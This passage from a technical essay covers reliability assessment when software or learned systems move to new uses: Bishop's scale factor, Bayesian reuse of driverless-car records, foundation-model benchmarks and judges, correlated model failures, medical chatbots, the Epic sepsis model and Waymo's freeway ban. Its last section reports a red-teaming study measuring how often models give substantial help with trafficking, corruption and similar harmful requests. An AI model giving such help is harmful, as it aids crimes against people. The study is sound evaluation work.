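| Average (scale factor) | | | 1 | 17.2 |

After even testing, the limit does not change, because the extra use of one branch cancels out the reduced use of the other. After uneven testing, it rises by a factor of 17.2, almost entirely because of the branch that the tests seldom reached. Bishop calls a test profile "fair" if it runs each branch in proportion to the amount of code it leads to. In theory, a fairly tested program has the same limit under every profile. Loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another make fair testing practically impossible in a real program, but testers can at least give more attention to code that rarely runs.

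The scale factor of 1 is an average over all possible fault locations. If the program's only fault is in branch 2 and the tests were uneven, a switch to even use makes it fail 50 times as often, not 17.2. Bishop and Povyakalo later adapted their method to code segments. The adapted version uses the worst segment instead of the average, and gives factors of 1.98 and 50 for this example.

The averaging also makes Bishop's method less strict about code that has never run. He allows for a fault that causes a failure every time the code runs, but multiplies this by the chance that the segment contains a fault. A short untested segment therefore adds little to his bound, whereas an untested demand class adds its whole share to Bishop and Povyakalo's bound.

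Bishop checked his method on two programs with known faults. One, from an experiment called PODS, decides when to shut down a reactor and had 12 known faults. He ran it on three sets of random inputs: one favoured middle values, one favoured extreme values and one treated all values alike. For a program tested mostly on middle values and then used mostly on extreme ones, the predicted scale factor was 346. For the reverse change it was only 6.2, because extreme inputs exercise more of the code that checks for values out of range. He also measured how often each fault caused a failure under each set of inputs, and calculated the effect of changing the profile after testing. A change from mostly middle values to all values alike raised the failure probability sharply, but not above the adjusted limit. The results for the other program, a European Space Agency tool for designing antennas with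 28 known faults, were also consistent with the method.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from two programs and a few profiles. Bishop called for tests on a wider range of software and did not recommend replacing realistic test profiles with fair ones.

### The same code with different numbers

Judging from the findings of the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, Bishop's method, which he did not apply to Ariane 5, would probably have carried Ariane 4's good record over to the conversion that failed almost unchanged. That conversion had also run after lift-off on Ariane 4, so engineers planning the first Ariane 5 flight would have expected it to run about as often as before. Its ratio would therefore have been close to 1.

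On Ariane 5, only the size of the horizontal bias had changed. Bishop acknowledges that if a new use brings more of the values that trigger a fault, the fault can cause more failures even though its code segment runs no more often. He assumes that this does not happen, an assumption he calls "open to challenge", but it did happen on Ariane 5.

The code that shut down the processor after an exception had presumably never run on an Ariane 4 flight, and Bishop's method draws attention to such code. But nobody expected it to run on Ariane 5, so it would not have affected the calculated bound.

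Bishop and Povyakalo's formula also works with classes of input values. If engineers had sorted flights by the largest horizontal bias they would produce, flights above 32,767 would have been an untested class, and the bound for Ariane 5 would have been 1. But to sort flights this way, they would have had to identify that variable and calculate its value on the new trajectory. They could then have found the fault by comparing the value with the limit, without any statistics.

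### When the new setting is probably no worse

A record is harder to carry over if the failure probabilities within each class may also have changed. Makers of driverless cars often face this problem because they keep updating their software and moving into new places. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that repeating most of the road testing each time seems unaffordable.

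One response is *conservative Bayesian inference*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states how likely each possible failure probability is before seeing the evidence (the prior), then updates it with the evidence. Few people could justify a complete prior, so in the conservative version the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable answer. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) applied this approach to software that replaces an older system and is thought to be better. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to an unchanged car in a new environment, and *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) connected it with the idea of "proven in use".

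Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give an example with a car that has driven in one city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Its software and the roads stay the same. A demand is one driving scenario, and the assessor wants to know whether the car fails on no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

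- There is an 80% chance that the car fails on no more than one winter scenario in 10,000.
- There is the same chance that it does so in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that its failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter.

The third belief comes from comparing the seasons. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can then replace about 120 clean summer ones. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the confidence that the car meets the target is 0.844 with no winter record and 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios, and more winter driving barely increases it.

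The winter record would count for much more under Bishop and Povyakalo's method. With two classes, difficult and ordinary, the largest ratio is 0.91/0.86, so S is 1.06 and 1,000 winter scenarios count as about 945 summer ones. But that calculation assumes that the car's failure rate within each class is the same in both seasons. Comparing 945 with 120 suggests how much an assessor loses by giving up that assumption, though only roughly, because the two figures come from different kinds of statistics.

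A simplified version shows why more winter driving stops helping. Suppose that in each season the car is either safe, and never fails, or unsafe, and fails on more than one scenario in 1,000. The following probabilities fit the three beliefs:

| | Safe in winter | Unsafe in winter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in summer | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe in summer | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A very long clean winter record rules out the right-hand column. The chance that the car is safe in summer then rises from 0.8 to 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. It can't go higher without summer evidence, because a car that is safe in winter and unsafe in summer would produce the same winter record.

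The winter record quickly loses value as the assessor's probability that summer is worse rises. If that probability is 20%, the least favourable table assigns 0.6 to a car that is safe in both seasons and 0.2 to one that is safe only in winter. A perfect winter record then leaves a confidence of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which is below the initial 0.8. The break-even point in this simplified version is 16%. Above that, no amount of winter driving can guarantee an increase in confidence.

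If the assessor expects the new setting to be worse, the third belief has no basis. The old record can still bound the failure probability, but only if the assessor can justify a limit on how much worse the new setting is. For example, if the car fails at most five times as often there, the old bound rises fivefold. The scale factor S provides such a limit when the failure probabilities within each class stay the same. Otherwise the limit has to come from other evidence about the car and the new setting.

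The published confidences seem too high to be worst-case values, even under the stated beliefs. Suppose there is no winter record, and the assessor gives an 80% chance to a summer failure probability of exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance to one just above one in 1,000. This prior is compatible with all three beliefs, but 200 clean summer scenarios raise the confidence only to 0.827, below the published 0.844. The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 may therefore also be inaccurate. The difference is hard to explain because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem for brevity.

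The 90% figure is also a judgement. Having fewer difficult scenarios makes summer more likely to be no worse than winter, but it doesn't establish that the probability is 90% rather than 80%. In the simplified version, that difference decides whether the winter record helps at all. The car might also cope well with rain but badly with something more common in summer. The Ariane 5 team may well have been 90% sure that the new flight would be no harder on the alignment software than the old ones.

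The most direct way to reduce this doubt is to collect evidence in the new setting while little is at stake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer introduces driverless cars in stages. Early stages limit the risk, and each period of safe driving supports a stronger prediction about the next.

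## What differs when the reused component is a foundation model

The methods described so far need a list of demand classes, an oracle that recognises failures, and software that stays the same. A company that builds a product on a foundation model may have none of these. The weighted sum still holds, but its inputs are harder to obtain.

| Part of the argument | Conventional software | Foundation model |
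|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Holds | Holds |
| Demand classes | Engineers can often list them from the specification | Nobody has a full list before launch |
| Demands within a class | About equally hard, if engineers choose the classes well | Difficulty can change with the wording |
| Oracle | Often a check against a specification | People or other models, who make mistakes |
| Independence | A reset between demands often secures it | Each turn of a conversation depends on earlier turns |
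| Version | Usually changes when the owner installs an update | The supplier and the deployer can both change it |

### Classes, wording and judges

Engineers can list the demand classes of a reactor's protection system in advance because it responds to a limited set of conditions, but people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. Zhao would describe a deployer's profile by what users want, their language and expertise, the conversation so far and the documents the model can retrieve. Twenty kinds of request in five languages, from three kinds of user with four kinds of document, make 1,200 classes. Many will have no tests, and for those Bishop and Povyakalo's bound has to allow for failure on every demand. Broader classes are easier to fill with tests, but they can hide differences that matter, as a single class for "launches of an Ariane rocket" would have hidden the difference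 between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 flights.

Measuring the failure probability for a single class can be easier than it was for reactor software, because models fail more often. If a model fails on 40 of 400 test questions, its failure probability on questions of that kind is probably between 7% and 13%. A deployer who can tolerate such a rate needs hundreds of tests per class rather than thousands.

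Even a narrow class can hide wide variation, because a model may respond differently when someone rewords the same request. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues on LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model from Meta. Its accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points with the layout of the prompt, although the meaning stayed the same. That was an extreme result on an old model, and it does not show how often users would choose a bad layout. But it does mean that each qᵢ in the weighted sum is itself a weighted sum. If users phrase a demand of class i in form v with probability kᵢᵥ, and the model fails on that form with probability qᵢᵥ, then

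qᵢ = kᵢ₁qᵢ₁ + kᵢ₂qᵢ₂ + …

Suppose a model fails on 5% of carefully worded questions and 40% of hurried ones. A developer who tests only careful wording will report a 5% failure rate, but a deployer whose users write 30% of their questions in a hurry will see 15.5%. The scale factor would not reveal this difference, because the mix of classes is the same.

The test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct, is also less certain. An awkward phrase is less serious than wrong medical advice, and a refusal to answer may or may not count as a failure. The judge will also make mistakes. Suppose a model fails on 2% of tasks, and the judge misses a fifth of these failures but wrongly rejects 3% of good answers. The measured failure rate will be about 4.5%, and running more tests will reduce the random error in that figure without bringing it closer to 2%.

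Automated judges seem to be better at recognising wrong answers than at classifying them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared an automated judge with two other models and with native speakers of eleven languages. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.854 and 0.932 on whether an answer was correct, but only between 0.049 and 0.348 on whether a failure was of one particular kind. This is a problem for a deployer who can tolerate only some kinds of failure.

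A model used as a judge may also share the mistakes of the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) graded models against the answers of leading models instead of the correct answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

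### Conversations and changing versions

A model's answer depends on what came before it in the conversation. As with other software that remembers earlier inputs, the remedy is to count the whole sequence, here a conversation, as one demand. Testers who count each response separately will overestimate how much they know. If n responses come from conversations of m turns each, and the outcomes within a conversation have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

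n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent responses. With 2,000 responses, ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 540. Separate conversations can also be related, for example if they draw on the same faulty document.

A foundation model is harder to keep unchanged. Zhao counts the model's weights, system prompt, retrieved material, filters and request routing as parts of the version under assessment. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, can change its failure probability in every class. An added tool can fail or change independently of the model. The supplier may also update the model behind an online service, and Zhao cites evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour changed substantially between versions released months apart.

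For conventional software, any change of version restarts the count of failure-free demands. Applied strictly to foundation models, this rule would leave many deployers with almost no record. They could keep some of the old evidence if they had good reason to think the new version was no worse, but they would first have to know the version had changed.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

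Developers usually measure models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Zhao compares most benchmarks to debug testing, in which engineers look for faults by choosing difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing instead samples demands as users would present them, to check whether failures are rare enough. The failure rate on cases chosen for their difficulty doesn't predict how often the software will fail in ordinary use.

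A benchmark can make a model look worse or better than it will be in use. It can make a model look better by, for example, listing four possible answers with each question, which few users do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without such a list, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% without it.

In Zhao's example of an acceptance claim, a company accepts a version of a model that handles billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. An estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9% would not be good enough. Benchmark results can contribute to such a claim if reweighted to match actual use, but reweighting cannot make up for kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out.

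### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents a method, HIP-LLM, that builds the usage profile into the estimate. It works as follows:

1. The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into subdomains.
2. For each subdomain, the assessor enters the number of test tasks and the number of successes. The assessor also gives a range of prior beliefs about how well the model does in each domain and how similar its subdomains are.
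3. The method estimates the success probability in each subdomain. One with few tests borrows evidence from others in its domain, but separate domains share nothing.
4. It combines these estimates into a weighted sum, using the share of each subdomain and domain in the profile.
5. It repeats the calculation across the range of prior beliefs and keeps the highest and lowest results.

The method outputs a band of probability distributions for the model's success rate under that profile. It can also give the chance that the model completes the next n tasks without a failure, which falls quickly as n grows. A model that succeeds on 81% of tasks has about a 12% chance of completing ten in a row.

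HIP-LLM assesses four models on two sets of programming tasks and two sets of reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two reading sets. As the share of questions from the harder set rises from 10% to 90%, its failure rate rises from 10.6% to 15.4%, while GPT-4o's rises from 13% to 41%. A deployer who doesn't know what mix of questions users will ask therefore takes a smaller risk with Sonnet 4.5 than with GPT-4o, at least on these two kinds of question.

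In another of their experiments, Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 Python problems on its first attempt and 49.4% in at least one of three attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 47.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 85%. So although the model picks its words partly at random, it mostly fails on the same problems each time, much as a conventional program with faults does.

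The evidence for HIP-LLM is still thin. Without real usage data, the paper weighted each domain by its number of benchmark questions, so reading made up 85% of the profile. The text ranks GPT-4o close behind Sonnet 4.5 overall, but the paper's accuracies and weights give GPT-4o about 68% and the other three models 80% or 81%. In a simulation with large samples and a known success rate, HIP-LLM's central estimates were slightly further from the truth with the correct profile than with one based on sample sizes. All the errors were under 0.011, so this is not evidence against using a profile, but it does not show a benefit either. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session.

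### When many products share one model

If a hundred companies build products on the same model, an input that causes the model to fail may cause all hundred products to fail, much as one out-of-range number shut down both of Ariane 5's identical inertial reference units. Researchers call this the component-sharing hypothesis. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues gave it important support in 2022 by measuring how often systems with shared components reject the same people.

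Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring by having firms rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model with identical instructions and got identical rankings, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% does not measure error alone.

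Deployers of the same model share its failures, which also limits what they can learn from one another. They can pool their records for the kinds of task they have in common. But if none of their users has sent an invoice in Greek, a hundred clean records are no better evidence than one that the model can handle Greek invoices.

A company might try to protect itself by using a second model from another supplier, as aircraft designers use backup units of a different design. Whether this works depends on how often different models fail together. Kim and colleagues examined over 350 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where chance would give 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came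 from different companies.

Tieman and Markou (2026) compared pairs of models more carefully in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, then adjusted for each model's error rate and for how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. They also used a compression program to detect shared patterns in the models' free-form writing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Choosing a backup that writes differently may help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

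How often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often a whole group does. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and any two of them fail together on a quarter. All three might fail together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. Chen therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. This count is the best recent measurement for a company that wants to combine models, because no vote or selection among their answers can succeed on those questions. The pool had 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 suppliers. The mathematics tests covered all 67, and the programming test covered 18.

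| Task | Questions | All models wrong | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% | 0–3% |

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted that all 67 language models would fail the same 2.1% of questions, less than half the observed share. The zero for multiple choice is probably partly due to guessing, since only one of dozens of models has to guess correctly for a question not to count as failed by all.

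A wrong answer key or a faulty grader could inflate these shares. Weak models can't, because a question counts only if the strongest models also fail. Chen found that an earlier version of the grader had understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and corrected the error. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* reports a benchmark in which some questions did not match their reference answers, so sound responses looked like failures. MATH-500 has only 17 shared failures, so a few such errors would change the result noticeably.

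Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a broader objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, not because the models share a weakness. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own results, so questions that expose a weakness shared by all the models would also look hard. The data could not settle whether the agreement came from difficult questions or a shared weakness.

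For a deployer choosing a backup, it matters less whether two models fail on the same question because it is hard or because their training was similar. Either way, the user gets no correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed tended to choose the same wrong answer.

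None of this makes a shared model bad in itself. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out altogether. They point out that a single system can combine many algorithms and do at least as well as those algorithms used separately. But a single model behind many products is not such a system, and the Colombian result shows that simple voting may not be enough to create one.

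### Does reliability belong to the model or to its use?

Zhao accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models' general capabilities, but argues that reliability depends instead on how often particular users will meet a particular failure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). They give the example of a phishing email, which may look like any other message about a deadline. The harm lies in the page it links to, and the model has no access to that page, so it cannot determine whether it is helping a marketer or a criminal.

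That essay supports Zhao less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate or careless misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also think it makes sense to study models on their own when the worry is unreliable legal or medical advice. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. That argument is about where to intervene, and reliability could still depend on use.

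The opposing view is that performance carries over better for foundation models than for conventional software. The fault in Ariane's alignment software lay in one conversion, and years of correct results from the rest of the code gave no evidence about it. A model trained on many tasks seems to use some of the same abilities for all of them, so one that reads contracts well will probably read leases well too. Even HIP-LLM, which Zhao helped to develop, relies on this idea when it shares evidence between related subdomains.

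The strongest evidence for this position comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each question requires. They also built an ability profile for each of 15 models from its results, and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. These predictions were better than those of methods that worked from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen.

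Zhou and colleagues also agree with part of Zhao's case. They note that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition is a poor predictor even of its average score on other mathematics benchmarks. Their results suggest that a model's abilities carry over to new tasks even when its scores do not. But their new tasks were still benchmark questions, and a method can predict better than a rival and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

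Much of the disagreement disappears in the weighted sum. The model's abilities largely determine the q's, while its users determine the p's, the wording and what counts as a failure. As models improve, the p's may matter less in absolute terms. If a model fails on at most 1% of demands in every class, no mix of those classes can raise the overall failure rate above 1%. But a better model is not necessarily more reliable in every respect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends measuring separately whether a system behaves consistently, copes with unusual conditions and recognises when it is likely to fail.

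The remaining dispute is whether anyone can predict the q of an untested class from the classes already tested. An experiment could help settle it. Researchers would fix one version of a model and choose several dozen products, including some with unusual users or tasks, before seeing how well the model worked in any of them. They would predict the failure rate in each product from the model's ability profile and, separately, from a few hundred of that product's own tasks, ideally taken from recorded use. Human experts would then check a fresh sample of the model's answers.

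If the ability profile predicted about as well as the local tests, even for the unusual products, deployers could rely much more on the developer's measurements. If it predicted well for familiar products but badly for unusual ones, deployers would be safer following Zhao's position. The researchers would have to report the worst errors as well as the average, because a method that is accurate for 45 products out of 50 could still miss a failure as serious as Ariane 5's among the other five.

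## Cases where a learned system's measured record met a new use

Predictions about how a learned system will perform in a new use are easier to judge when someone has measured it in both the old use and the new one. Researchers have done this for medical chatbots and a hospital warning system. Waymo's driverless taxis have a long record on city streets and a short, troubled one on freeways.

### Medical advice with a person in between

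In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

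The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

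On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models on the same scenarios named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The failure rate for naming a condition therefore rose about thirteenfold, from 5% to over 65%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users but was better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded at this, about 47% of the control group would have. The paper's abstract understates this result, saying only that the chatbot users did "no better".

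The scoring probably explains part of the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The recommended course of action is a fairer comparison because each answer had to give exactly one. On that measure, the gap was about 12 percentage points, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

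The transcripts show that information got lost in both directions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because participants decided what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the possible answers.

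The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came after the model had answered. Relevant conditions appeared in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

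In terms of the weighted sum, the participants changed both the demands and the surrounding system, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure the effect of either change. The models received incomplete messages instead of full scenarios, and a person without medical training then decided which of their suggestions to use.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often use medical exam questions to judge whether a model is ready to give health advice. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions from the MedQA dataset about the same conditions as the scenarios they gave to users. The models scored higher on these questions than their users did on the scenarios in 56 of 60 comparisons. The exam scores also gave little indication of which scenarios users would do badly on. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the relevant questions while fewer than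 20% of its users succeeded.

Simulated patients did much better than real people, although simulated conversations look like a better test. A language model played the patient in each scenario and consulted each of the three models, ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%.

The simulated scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. A slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose one point for every one-point rise in the simulated scores. The slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the course of action, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where there was no visible relationship. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

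The simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. Real people with the same symptoms differ in what they mention and which advice they believe. Ten runs of one simulated patient are closer to ten conversations with one person than to conversations with ten people, and more runs would not capture much more of that variation. Recorded conversations, like those OpenAI has replayed through its models, at least contain what real users wrote.

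The trial has important limits. The participants were not ill, and people with frightening symptoms may behave differently. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions. The data date from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. Newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better. The measured failure rates should not be applied to current models, but there is still reason to test those models with real people, because a higher exam score does not show that the conversations have improved.

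### An earlier case: the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals faced a similar problem before chatbots. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, sold a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

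Wong and colleagues mainly measured the chance that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher risk score than one who did not. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model, but they found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

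Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently, so part of the drop may come from the change in oracle rather than the change in patients. Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a reasonable point about deployment, but it also implies that a hospital could not rely on Epic's published figure without first tuning the model locally.

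In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. Two years later, Kamran and colleagues reported another problem with the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Some of its apparent skill had come from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicions. Both studies took place at Michigan, so they do not show how the model did elsewhere.

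### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has a far larger record than either medical example. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
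|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's record seems to have carried over well from city to city. Its highest crash rate is only about 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest. The percentage reduction varies mostly because the human rates do. Waymo's own crash rate would therefore probably predict its rate in a sixth city better than the 82% reduction would.

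Independent research supports the overall finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction. But the two analyses cover different years and count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

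None of Waymo's figures in the table support a claim about freeways. The company describes its freeway mileage as "limited" and compares crash rates only for surface streets, leaving freeways out of the human figures. It plans to publish separate freeway results once it has enough miles. Waymo had driven autonomously on freeways for years, but it began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The safety record ends in June 2026, a month after Waymo first suspended those trips, so it can include only about six months of that service.

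The suspension followed errors at roadworks. The Washington Times (2026), citing Waymo's recall filing, reported that the company's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in the filing that the software might fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, listed 3,871 driving systems as potentially affected.

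Waymo changed the software and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in every city where it offered them.

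Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It has kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026) and says it is working with the state to resume the service. The state wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

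Waymo may be right that these errors are rare, but the reports cover only the cars that entered closures, not those that handled them correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure probability from them. The 16 entries are also far from independent, because they happened on only four dates. Several cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same time, much as Ariane 5's two inertial units did. But the November entries came after Waymo had tried to correct the problem, so they are hard to dismiss as bad luck.

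The crash record and the ban are consistent because they concern different failures on different roads. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes, but it puts construction workers at risk. Waymo could have had an excellent crash record on freeways and still had this fault.

Even for crashes, the city record cannot replace freeway miles. Human drivers on the surface streets where Waymo operates have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles. If their rate on freeways were the same, Waymo would need about 14 million freeway miles without such a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars have fewer of them per mile. An assessor could use the conservative Bayesian method to count some of the city driving, but would first need reason to think that freeways were probably no harder for the software.

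Waymo's record also combines miles driven by different versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from the old miles. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent because the service has grown so quickly, and that dividing them by version would leave too little data for each. It checks each new version separately before release. That is a sensible way to run a fleet, but confidence in the newest version therefore depends on those checks as well as the 271 million miles.

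### One model, seven kinds of harmful request

A model's failure rate can also vary widely within a single test. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked models to help with seven kinds of harmful activity, with 20 scenarios for each kind. Each model answered every request three times, and an answer counted as a failure if it gave substantial help. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, failed on 8% of requests about human trafficking and 93% of requests to design surveillance systems. Its average over the seven kinds was 44%, which would be a poor estimate of the failure rate for a deployer whose users mostly made one kind of request.

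The pattern was similar for other models, though much weaker for commercial products.

| Kind of request | Five open models | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 0% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 3.7% |
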